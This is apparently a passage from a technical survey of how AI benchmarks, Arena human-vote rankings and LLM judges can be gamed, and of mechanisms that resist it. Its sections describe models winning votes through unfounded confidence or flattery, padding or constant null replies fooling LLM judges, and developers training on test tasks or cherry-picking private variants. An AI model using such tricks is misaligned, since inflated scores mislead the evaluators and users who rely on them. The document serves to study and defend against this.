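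*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, looked for signs of gaming by comparing two estimates of each model's capability, one from benchmarks that developers might optimize for and one from other benchmarks. The gaps between the estimates were not much larger than those from random splits, so the paper found no statistically significant evidence of gaming. This is mildly reassuring, but if every developer trained for the same benchmark to the same extent, the statistical model would treat that benchmark as easier, and there would be little difference to detect.

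### Training for the benchmark

A developer misreports by submitting a system, or a selection of results, that doesn't represent the ability the score is supposed to measure. The most direct way to do this is to train the model on the test questions.

In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) ask how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place. They treat each task as a voter that ranks the models. Training on a task then resembles bribing a voter to move one candidate to the top, which election theorists call shift bribery. The calculation assumes that training on a task raises the score on that task to 100% and changes nothing else.

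They repeated it with every model as the would-be winner, using 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the number of tasks that the median model would need.

| How the leaderboard ranks models | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
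| Matching or beating each rival on at least half the tasks | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Averages are vulnerable because a large gain on a few tasks can make up for small deficits elsewhere. A model that trails by an average of 2 points over 57 subjects is 114 points behind, so it can take the lead by raising three subjects from 60% to 100%, which adds 120 points. The *mean win rate* limits this. It is the share of rivals that a model matches or beats on each task, averaged over tasks. A model that already beats 90% of its rivals on a subject can raise its win rate there by only 10 points, however much its accuracy improves.

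Models near the top are a more likely source of cheating than the median model because they need fewer tasks to take the lead. On MMLU, 14% of models could reach first place by training on five subjects or fewer when ranked by average score, and 5% could when ranked by mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, the figures are about 1% and 0.5%.

Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the cheapest set of tasks is NP-hard under the mean win rate, so no known method solves every case quickly as the number of tasks grows. This offers little protection in practice, because benchmarks have only dozens of tasks and Gordienko and colleagues computed the exact minimum with standard software. A developer who doesn't care about the cost can also skip the calculation and train on every task.

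A weakness of the mean win rate is that a model's score depends on which other models are included. HELM, the project that ran the MMLU tests, cited this dependence when it chose average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025. The dependence can also give developers a reason to enter extra models, as they can on rankings based on human votes.

A developer can train for the kinds of task a benchmark contains even if the test questions are kept out of training. Truong and colleagues' remedy is to draw tasks at random from an unpublished set. They also calculate how quickly this protection weakens as tasks are revealed. In one version of their model, where the developer starts with accurate beliefs about which tasks matter, the loss to society is at most 4B × m/(m + F). B is the largest possible difference in score on any task, m is the number of tasks revealed so far, and F is the number of possible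 tasks.

With 1,000 possible tasks and ten revealed per round, the limit is 36% of B after ten rounds. After 34 rounds the limit exceeds B, the most anyone could lose, so it no longer guarantees anything. Revealing one task per round would make the protection last ten times as long but make each score about three times as noisy. Truong and colleagues conclude that the evaluator has to keep adding new kinds of task, using outside feedback about what the test has missed, not just draw new questions from the same mix.

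A developer can also respond to a leaderboard by improving real skills, in proportions that depend on the leaderboard's weights. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers who divide their spending among skills to maximize a weighted win rate minus costs. In this model, improving a skill with no weight does not raise the win rate, however useful the skill is. Developers who turn spending into skills in the same way can end up with identical skill profiles, while those with different strengths may specialize. In one example with two equally weighted skills, each of two developers is four times as productive at a different skill and invests only in that one. In another, the developers' methods differ greatly, but both concentrate on the skill with 65% of the weight and end up with nearly the same profile.

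Raman and colleagues studied data from the voting site LM Arena and the model marketplace OpenRouter. They found that developers improved most in categories where they lagged but kept some of their particular strengths. Scores at the top moved closer together while usage spread across more developers. These findings are consistent with a contest that improves real skills, but votes and usage can't show what happened to skills that no category measures.

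### Reusing a hidden test set

Even a developer who never sees the test questions can learn about them from the scores. Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the developer submits 1,000 sets of random answers. About half the sets score above 50% by luck. If the developer takes a majority vote among those sets on each question, the combined answers score about 71% on this test and about 50% on any new one.

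The *Ladder*, a mechanism by Blum and Hardt, limits what entrants can learn from the scores. The leaderboard publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. With a margin of 3 percentage points, the 1,000 random submissions would typically produce only two or three different scores, which is too few for a useful vote.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) compares how large the hidden test has to be under two ways of reporting results. Reporting an accurate score for each of k submissions, when each can depend on earlier results, requires a number of questions that grows in proportion to √k. The Ladder tracks only the best score so far, and the number of questions it requires grows with log k. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million multiplies √k by about 32 but only doubles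 log k.

Ordinary reuse of test sets has done less damage than the worst case suggests. When researchers built new test sets for two image benchmarks, accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), differences between the old and new images explain most of the drop. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that improvements on the old tests largely carried over to the new ones. A study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions also found little severe overfitting. Blum and Hardt's explanation is that researchers mostly respond to convincing improvements over the previous best, as if a Ladder were in place.

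Allouah and Duchi show that this explanation weakens when a benchmark reports several criteria. A submission that sets no overall record can still be the best for someone who cares mainly about coding, or about coding and cost, so many more submissions reveal something new. If users can weight the criteria as they like, the necessary test size grows exponentially with the number of criteria until it reaches the √k level, which takes only on the order of log k criteria. This happens even if the leaderboard names the best model without giving a score.

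They tested this with saved results from four language-model benchmarks. Their attack created thousands of "routers", each of which sent every question to one of two models by a random rule. It then built a final router from the rules that the leaderboard feedback favored. One version of the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score. The other revealed a router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on all of them. The table shows how often the final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

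| Benchmark | Overall records only | Scores on every task |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |

The final router did not rank first on the held-out questions in any of the 250 trials per benchmark. The high rates in the middle column aren't evidence against the Ladder, because the leaderboard in that column revealed every new record, however small. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a percentage point on HELM Capabilities, the rate fell from 56.0% to 8.4% with overall records and from 93.2% to 66.8% with scores on every task.

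The attack used 32,768 submissions on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on LiveBench, far more than an honest developer would make, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in normal development. An evaluator can make the problem less likely by limiting submissions and requiring a clear improvement before releasing new scores. Withholding the task scores would help more, but users need them to choose a model for their own work. An evaluator who still publishes them can keep a second group of questions, used rarely, to check whether the same models rank highest.

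## Checking rankings built from human votes

Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, ranks AI models by human votes. A user types a prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the user votes for one reply or declares a tie. Because users write their own prompts, Arena gets new ones every day, while a hidden test set becomes less useful as it is reused. But Arena has no answer key, so a false reply can win if the voter likes it. An audit has to cover the model that writes the replies, the developer that decides which models to enter, and the people who vote, because each can gain from a different kind of misreport.

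### How votes become scores

Arena uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each competitor a strength R. The probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C, the odds are 1.5 to 1 each time. The Bradley-Terry model multiplies these odds, so it predicts that A will beat C with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time, even if no votes compare A and C directly. Arena then rescales the strengths to work like chess ratings, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes.

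*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* shows that this would give the same order as counting wins if every pair of models had the same number of votes. Vote counts on Arena are uneven, partly because new models have had less time to collect votes. Since July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the calculation has given less weight to battles that appear often.

A modest gain in votes can move a model far up the ranking because the leads are small. In early 2026, the top model won only 58% of votes against the model in 20th place, a lead of about 56 rating points.

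### When a confident answer beats a hedged one

Suppose a model answers a factual question and assigns a probability of 0.6 to its answer being right. An honest reply gives the answer and admits the doubt. As an illustration, say this hedged reply wins 50% of votes, while a confident reply wins 65% when the voter notices no error and loses when the voter notices one. If voters notice a share d of errors, the confident reply wins with probability 0.65 × (1 − 0.4d), which is higher than the hedged reply's 50% as long as d is below about 58%.

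If the model believes its answer is right with probability b, and voters notice a share d of errors, the confident reply does better whenever (1 − b) × d is less than 0.23. If voters notice every error, sounding sure does better only when the model's belief is above 77%. If they notice half, the threshold drops to 54%. If they notice fewer than 23%, a confident guess beats a hedge however unlikely the guess is to be right. Voters therefore penalize wrong answers least on the subjects they know little about, because they notice fewer errors there.

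Voters often ask about things they don't know, so they probably miss many errors, although a conflicting reply from the other model may make them suspicious. If voters notice 30% of errors, the model that is 60% confident in its answer wins 57% of votes by sounding certain. Over a whole leaderboard, a gain that large would nearly equal the gap between first and 20th place.

The votes create a similar incentive to agree with the user. On the text leaderboard, the person who wrote the prompt also casts the vote, so someone with a mistaken belief judges the reply that corrects it. A model that goes along with the mistake loses votes for doing so only if the user discovers the mistake.

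To replace the illustrative figures, an auditor needs to know how much voters reward confidence and how often they catch errors. Liu (2026) ran a logistic regression on 140,000 Arena battles to find out why models win. An auditor could add a count of hedging phrases to a similar regression and run it separately on correct and incorrect responses to questions with known answers. The difference between the two results would show how strongly voters punish confident errors.

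### What style control corrects

Voters also respond to how a reply looks. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group where Arena began, introduced *style control*. It adjusts for the length of a reply and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and list items. The log-odds that A beats B become

R_A − R_B + β × (style of A − style of B)

Each feature has its own β, which measures how much voters reward that feature. The program estimates the βs along with the strengths, which is possible because each model's replies vary in length.

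Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, which is log-odds of 0.41, and A's replies are usually longer. If the program estimates that the extra length adds 0.30 to the log-odds, it attributes only the remaining 0.11 to A's strength. Log-odds of 0.11 correspond to a win rate of about 53%.

Arena reported that in its first style-controlled rankings, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. These changes are good evidence that style and rank were connected, but they don't show how much of the connection was undeserved. Longer replies may contain more useful detail, and the adjustment removes credit for that too.

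Style affected search votes differently from votes in other settings, so in August 2025 Arena went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model for its search leaderboard. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles partway through. In these battles, the left-hand reply had an advantage, and so did models from the same company as the earlier replies in the chat, so Arena now corrects for both.

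None of the four original style features measures confidence, flattery or emoticons, so a model can still win votes with these without any deduction. Controlling for length may even discourage hedging slightly. If voters generally reward longer replies, the adjustment deducts for extra length, so a caveat that adds words but wins no votes lowers the model's score.

Arena has also started ranking AI agents by what happens in their sessions, which creates different incentives. Its original Steerability score measured whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. A model could earn credit only after making a mistake, so making more mistakes gave it more chances. In September 2026, Arena changed the score to cover every reply it could judge.

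### Entering the same model twice

A developer reports honestly to Arena by entering each distinct model once. Suppose two developers have equally good models at the top of the ranking. Luck in the votes decides which comes first, so each has a 1/2 chance. If one developer enters a copy of its model under another name, it owns two of the three equal competitors, and its chance rises to about 2/3. With nine copies plus the original, its chance would be about 10/11.

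*Strategic Candidacy* proves that submitting a copy of a model can help its developer under Arena's method, even if everyone votes exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. A copy gives the developer another chance at a high score by luck, which always helps. It also adds a competitor for every other model, which can raise or lower the developer's chances. The paper proves that the first effect is larger than the second once there are enough models and enough votes per pair. For this to hold, the model must also have a real chance of topping some leaderboard that matters to the developer, and the developer must have a real chance of losing it. With unlimited votes, the best model would always win, so developers couldn't benefit from luck.

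The paper also simulated copying on Arena's leaderboards from January 1, 2026. It treated the published scores as the true strengths, added up to five copies of a model, and generated new votes. On the coding, expert and multi-turn leaderboards, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, a single copy lifted some models by about eight places on average. The gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes per pair. Models in crowded parts of the ranking gained the most places, and those at the very top gained few because they had little room to rise.

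Under the proposed repair, *You-Rank-We-Rank*, each developer ranks its own models. The method then lowers the score of any model that outscores one its developer ranked higher. For example, if a developer enters two copies and ranks copy 1 first, and copy 1 scores 1405 and copy 2 scores 1420, copy 2 drops to 1405. If the scores are reversed, neither changes. In both cases the developer's best score is copy 1's, and it chose copy 1 before seeing any votes. In the example with two equal leaders, the developer's chance of first place returns to 1/2.

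Under this mechanism, a developer who does anything other than enter each distinct model once can gain at most on the order of 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair. Four times as many votes halve this limit. The detailed proof adds a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of models, and it doesn't give the constants, so the theorem alone can't show that the gain is small on a leaderboard with 30 votes per pair. The simulations are more reassuring because the average gain was close to zero, although a few models still rose by up to about two places.

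You-Rank-We-Rank also made the simulated rankings more accurate, even when developers misranked some of their own models. The advantage disappeared only when there were about as many misordered pairs as models. Applying the correction separately within each leaderboard would remove the incentive to rank a slightly worse model first, but the same two models would sometimes appear in different orders on different leaderboards.

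A developer that can add models over time can still get around the mechanism. It enters one copy of a model, waits for the score, and if the score is low, enters a second copy and ranks it above the first. The first copy's low score then can't lower the second's. Arena accepts new models all the time, so it would need a rule against this before adopting the mechanism.

### Private tests

A developer can also get extra draws by testing several variants privately and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. It found another 16 from Meta on the image leaderboard.

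To test whether this helps, they twice entered the same version of Aya-Vision-8B, a model made by the AI company Cohere. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, so they have a stake in the outcome, as does Arena.

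Arena replied that the confidence intervals for the identical entries overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer exploits this noise by keeping the higher score. Arena also rejected the claim that private testing could add 100 points, because the figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues also report their simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

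A rough calculation supports Arena's estimate if the variants are equally good. After 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of 50 such scores is about 14 points too high on average. With 27 variants and 1,000 votes each, the excess would be about 22 points. Another 3,000 votes after release would halve the 14-point excess if Arena kept the old votes, and remove it if Arena discarded them.

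But most of the benefit may come from real differences between variants. If the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, the top scorer after 3,000 votes will be about 42 points above average. Only about 4 of those points are luck, and the other 38 will remain however many new votes Arena collects, because voters prefer that variant.

Arena regards private testing as a benefit because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if voters prefer what users need. But if voters reward unfounded confidence, private testing helps a developer find its most overconfident variant, and new votes will favor that variant too.

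Private tests also give developers data to train on. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge. Training for ArenaHard or Arena may not raise a model's score on the other, even though their rankings have correlated closely. The experiment shows that Arena data can raise a model's win rate with that judge, but it is weaker evidence that the data would do the same with human voters.

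How much a developer benefits from a lucky score depends partly on which number people read. Alongside each model's rank, Arena publishes a *rank spread*, the range of ranks consistent with all the models' confidence intervals. The best rank in the range is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above the model's own. A reader who treats models with overlapping ranges as tied gives little credit for a lucky score. But Arena sorts the leaderboard by score and doesn't allow ties in the main rank, which a developer is more likely to advertise.

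### The Llama 4 submission and Arena's present rules

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download. Meta's announcement, reproduced on programmer Simon Willison's blog, cited an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users soon noticed that the public model lacked the Arena version's expressive, emoji-filled style.

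Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles. The Decoder (2025) reported that they showed longer and more heavily formatted replies with frequent emoticons. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model for human preference. The public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when Arena tested it.

The replies may have been as honest as any others, but the choice of model was a misreport because readers reasonably took the score to describe the Maverick they could download. The policy LMSYS (2024) published in March 2024 already limited the leaderboard to models that outsiders could use. But as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out, no rule specifically forbade testing customized versions, and Meta had put "experimental" in the name.

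Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require a developer that wants a score before release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the public version differs, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. Once a test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score. The April 2026 version of the rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The current rules no longer mention this option, which could have let a developer make a model's replies more appealing without changing the model.

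Arena still lets developers test several variants anonymously, see the results privately, and withdraw a variant at any time. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private result and to set a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at once. Arena has done neither, but it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until it has collected "enough fresh votes" after release. It doesn't define "enough" or say whether it discards the earlier votes, so an auditor can't calculate how much luck remains in the final score.

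### Raters who exaggerate

Votes can also shape how future models behave. Arena gives developers conversations from private tests, and its *Product Changelog* describes a system launched in July 2026 that ranks models using *reward models* based on millions of votes. A reward model predicts which reply people will prefer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a language model to produce replies that a reward model scores highly. A voter who knows this may choose a reply to push future models in the direction they want, even if they prefer the other reply.

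*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labelers, the people who compare replies for training. Developers can choose between two styles. Style A scores 1/2 for directness and 1/2 for politeness, while style B scores 3/4 for directness and 0 for politeness. Labeler 1 cares only about directness, and labeler 2 gives both qualities a weight of 1/2. Labeler 1 can exaggerate by voting as if politeness counted against a reply as much as directness counts in its favor.

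| | Value of style A | Value of style B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, honest | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 1, exaggerating | 0 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 2, honest | 1/2 | 3/8 |

MaxMin-RLHF is supposed to protect the less satisfied person, so it chooses the style that is best for whoever likes it least. With honest votes, the lower value is 1/2 for style A and 3/8 for style B, so it chooses A. If labeler 1 exaggerates, the lower value for A appears to be 0, and the method chooses B. The exaggeration raises labeler 1's real benefit from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers labeler 2's from 1/2 to 3/8.

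Adding up everyone's values instead doesn't solve the problem. If labeler 2 cares only about politeness, the honest totals are 1 for style A and 3/4 for style B. If labeler 1 exaggerates in the same way as before, A's apparent total drops to 1/2 and the method chooses B. Labeler 1's real value again rises from 1/2 to 3/4, but the group's real total falls from 1 to 3/4. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one strategic labeler can destroy nearly all of the group's benefit under a method of this type.

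A method is *strategyproof* if no labeler can gain by misreporting. Without further assumptions, strategyproof methods perform badly. With k labelers, the worst-case result is at most 1/k of the best achievable benefit, or a tenth with ten labelers. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, by which any strategyproof rule for choosing among three or more options must follow one fixed voter, consider only two fixed options, or pick at random among rules of these kinds. The fixed voter may want something that everyone else dislikes, and the two fixed options may be bad for everybody.

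Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that a developer can adjust each quality of the model independently, for example by making it more polite without making it less direct. They estimate how much weight each labeler gives to each quality and use the median weight. Suppose three labelers give politeness weights of 0, 0.3 and 0.5. If the first one pretends the weight is −1, the median stays at 0.3, but the average drops from 0.27 to −0.07, and a developer who used the average would train the model to be rude.

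In practice, the developer has to estimate these weights from a limited number of comparisons. The method therefore considers all weights that fit the data reasonably well and chooses the behavior whose worst-case result across those weights is best. Estimation errors leave some incentive to exaggerate, but the possible gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per labeler. The comparisons also have to cover the model's full range of possible behavior, because a labeler could push it in any direction.

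The drawback is a less accurate picture of what the group wants. One part of the possible loss shrinks as the number of labelers grows, but the other grows in proportion to that number, so doubling the group requires four times as many comparisons from each person to keep the second part constant. The median also ignores how strongly people feel. If 60% of labelers give politeness a weight of 0.1 and 40% give it −0.5, the average is −0.14 but the median is 0.1. The method would make the model more polite even though this lowers the group's total benefit, and adding more labelers with the same split of views wouldn't help.

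Since September 2025, Arena has used a simpler defense, removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. This can catch people who vote arbitrarily, but someone who exaggerates a dislike of politeness by always choosing the blunter reply looks the same as someone who really prefers blunt replies.

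## Checking automatic judges and text-similarity scores

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use programs to grade their models' text. An *LLM judge* is a language model that scores a text, sometimes by comparing it with a good answer, called the *reference*. Older programs measure only how similar the text is to the reference. BLEU and ROUGE-L measure overlap in wording, while BERTScore compares numerical representations of what the words mean.

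In this section, the model's report is a whole text, such as a summary, a medical answer or a review of a scientific paper. An honest text includes the relevant information the model has, stated with the model's actual level of confidence. A model can misreport by leaving information out to save effort, or by adding filler, polish or exaggeration to raise its score. An auditor can't calculate the best response, because there are too many possible texts and nobody can write a language model's grading rule as a usable formula. Instead, the auditor can alter texts in known ways and measure how the score changes.

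### Why agreement with people isn't enough

Developers usually choose an automatic metric by its correlation with human ratings. Suppose a judge's score is a reply's quality plus one point for every 100 words. If quality and length are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 3 points and 100 words, the judge's scores correlate with quality at 0.95. A model could still gain 6 points, or two standard deviations of quality, by adding 600 words of padding. The correlation was measured on replies without padding, so it can't show how well the scores would track quality once a model starts padding.

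*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* therefore adds two kinds of test. A *degradation test* removes or corrupts information and checks that the score falls. A *manipulation test* changes the text without adding information and checks that the score does not rise.

| Degradations | Manipulations |
|---|---|
| Swap in a response to a different task | Rephrase the text in another style |
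| Delete every other sentence | Add the same empty sentences to every text |
| Delete every other sentence and have a model fill the gaps | Make the opinions more favorable |
| Write a new text from weak context, such as a paper's abstract | Make the opinions less favorable |
| Cut the text to about a tenth of its length | Turn claims into hedged, noncommittal ones |
| Reverse the verdict but keep the topic and structure | Make every claim as strong as possible |

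The tests used three datasets of peer reviews, two of summaries and two of answers to questions. Some changes don't apply to every dataset; for example, a factual answer has no verdict to reverse. Each metric therefore went through 37 degradation tests and 30 manipulation tests.

The four LLM judges were GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On each of the four datasets with human ratings, one of these judges agreed with people better than any other metric. Yet manipulations significantly raised the judges' scores in 18 to 26 of the 30 tests. Even without manipulation, each text-similarity score correlated negatively with human ratings on at least one dataset. Cutting reviews from the machine-learning conference ICLR to about a tenth of their length raised their BERTScore by 1.3 standard deviations.

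The judges also gave higher marks to some superficial texts. For this test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote news summaries from only the headline and first paragraph, and answers from only the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored these summaries 0.28 standard deviations higher than the originals, the long answers 0.69 higher, and the medical answers 1.18 higher.

Some of the answers may have deserved their higher marks, because Claude Haiku 4.5 could have known enough to improve on the originals. That is less plausible for the summaries, since the model hadn't seen most of the article. The judges didn't always reward superficial texts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked them down by 1.65 standard deviations on one set of student peer reviews.

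### Marks for hedged answers

Like human voters, LLM judges may penalize a model for admitting doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases expressing certainty or doubt to answers without changing whether the answers were correct. Most judges gave lower marks to answers with these phrases, especially phrases expressing doubt. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models graded answers to job interview questions. Hedged answers scored 2.61 on average, compared with 3.28 for confident ones. Three methods reduced this bias overall, but some models stayed as biased or became more so.

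In the manipulation tests, however, hedged rewrites raised the scores from all four judges on all five datasets where that test applied. Strengthening the claims also raised the scores in 19 of those 20 cases. Since opposite changes had the same effect, much of the gain probably came from the polish that the rewriting model added. But on one set of long answers, hedged rewrites raised all four judges' scores more than strengthened ones did, so LLM judges don't always penalize hedging. An auditor can separate the effect of hedging from that of polish by having the same model rewrite each text twice, once with hedges and once without, and comparing the two scores.

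### Better judges and more judges

Stronger judges are less easily biased. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges and found that a fixed string of padding produced a bias of 0.55 in the small model Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 in the stronger MiniMax models. Swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of the small model's verdicts and 12–15% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that reasoning before the verdict also made a judge more robust to every bias tested.

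Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more of them. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.5, the formula in *When the Judge Changes* gives 82%. A manipulation that works on one judge may well work on the others, in which case a majority vote would give little protection.

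A judge may defer to a false claim even when it can check the work. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges inspected the same database transfer and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One judge, which had also read a false assessment attributed to an expert, scored the work 0.70 and failed it, while the other gave it 0.99.

### Rewarding shared information

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that a judge can reward a reply that has nothing to do with the prompt. A "null model" that gave the same reply to every prompt had a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with an LLM judge. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 on MT-Bench. Benchmark designers had already introduced controls for length and style, and the AlpacaEval figure is corrected for length.

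Giving the same reply to every task can't succeed if the metric measures what a reply reveals about its particular task. This idea comes from *peer prediction*, which economists developed for opinions that nobody can check. In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed scoring each person by how well their report predicts someone else's.

Suppose two reviewers each judge a paper good or bad. The two verdicts are equally common, and the reviewers agree 80% of the time. If one reviewer reports "good", the organizer predicts an 80% chance that the other will too, and gives the first reviewer that prediction's logarithmic score. A reviewer who thinks the paper is good expects a score of −0.50 for reporting "good" and −1.33 for reporting "bad". Honesty is therefore the best response, as long as the other reviewer is honest and the organizer knows how often the verdicts agree.

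In *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) generalize this by paying people for the *mutual information* between their reports, a measure of how much one report tells about the other. One version compares how often each pair of verdicts occurs with how often it would occur if the verdicts were unrelated. It adds up the sizes of the differences and halves the total. In the example, each matching pair occurs 40% of the time and each mismatched pair 10%, while unrelated verdicts would give 25% for all four. The four differences of 0.15 add up to 0.60, so the mutual information is 0.30.

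If one reviewer replaces half of their verdicts with coin tosses, the information the two reviewers' verdicts share falls from 0.30 to 0.15, and if they always say "good", it falls to zero. By the *data-processing inequality*, a reviewer can't raise it above 0.30 by altering their verdicts, unless they use new information about the other reviewer's verdicts. Likewise, rewording, padding or shortening a text can't increase the information it shares with an independent reference.

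But a reviewer who reverses every verdict still has a mutual information of 0.30, because anyone who knew about the reversal could undo it. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that if the organizer doesn't know in advance how the verdicts are distributed, no truthful payment scheme can guarantee that people earn strictly more by all being honest than by all relabeling their verdicts consistently. A metric for text must therefore also account for what the words mean.

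### Estimating it from text

Nobody can list the probability of every possible text, so practical metrics use a language model to estimate the mutual information. GEM, introduced by Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, compares how probable the reference is with and without the text being scored:

GEM = log P(reference | text) − log P(reference)

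If reading the text raises the language model's log probability for the reference from −200 to −185, the score is 15. Before the calculation, another model rewrites both texts in a standard style so that similar phrasing counts for less. A variant called GEM-S also gives the language model a synopsis, such as a paper's abstract, when computing both probabilities, so a review that only repeats the abstract gets a low score.

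*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, by Lu, Xu and colleagues, presents GPPM, which uses only the first term, −185 in this example. Dropping the rest doesn't change the ranking of texts for a fixed reference. If the language model's predictions are within ε of the true probabilities, by a standard measure of distance, a misreport can raise the expected score by at most ε.

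TVD-MI needs only yes-or-no answers from a language model. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, ask the model whether two texts come from the same source. The score is the share of yes answers for pairs that do come from the same source minus the share of yes answers for unrelated pairs.

Used as an ordinary judge without access to the news articles, GPT-4o-mini scored summaries with invented conspiracy theories at 0.78 and human-written ones at 0.12. TVD-MI, using the same model, scored the conspiracy summaries at 0.62 and the human ones at 0.64, which is the right order but a tiny gap. On paper reviews, TVD-MI gave low-effort reviews 0.89 and real human reviews 0.82, so it can rank texts wrongly too.

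### A score with two references

*Scoring Rules!* introduces a version that works claim by claim. A language model splits the reference into statements and checks which of them the text supports. It does the same with a reference for an unrelated task. The score is the share of statements from the first reference that the text supports minus the share from the second.

Suppose a review supports three of the five statements in another reviewer's report on the same paper. It also supports one of the five statements in a report on a different paper, perhaps that the writing is clear. Its score is 3/5 − 1/5 = 0.40. If the reviewer adds a stock remark asking for more experiments, and both reports contain that request, the score is 4/5 − 2/5, still 0.40. If the reviewer instead deletes the sentences behind two of the three matched statements, the score falls to 1/5 − 1/5 = 0. The experiments averaged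 the subtracted share over four unrelated reports, which made it depend less on chance.

The table compares the judges with three mutual-information scores. The correlations are averages over the four datasets with human ratings.

| Metric | Correlation with people | Degradations missed, of 37 | Manipulations that raised the score, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.48 | 5 | 19 |
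| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.47 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.44 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.42 | 10 | 26 |
| GEM | 0.30 | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI | 0.14 | 15 | 0 |
| Statement-level score | 0.28 | 3 | 0 |

TVD-MI passed every manipulation test, but this is limited evidence of robustness. A rise in the score counts as a pass if random noise hides it, so a metric that responds to very little can look robust. Degradation tests expose such a metric because they require the score to fall significantly. TVD-MI missed 15 degradations, including reversed verdicts on two of the three peer-review datasets. It can miss a reversed verdict because two reviews that disagree about a paper are still recognizably about the same paper.

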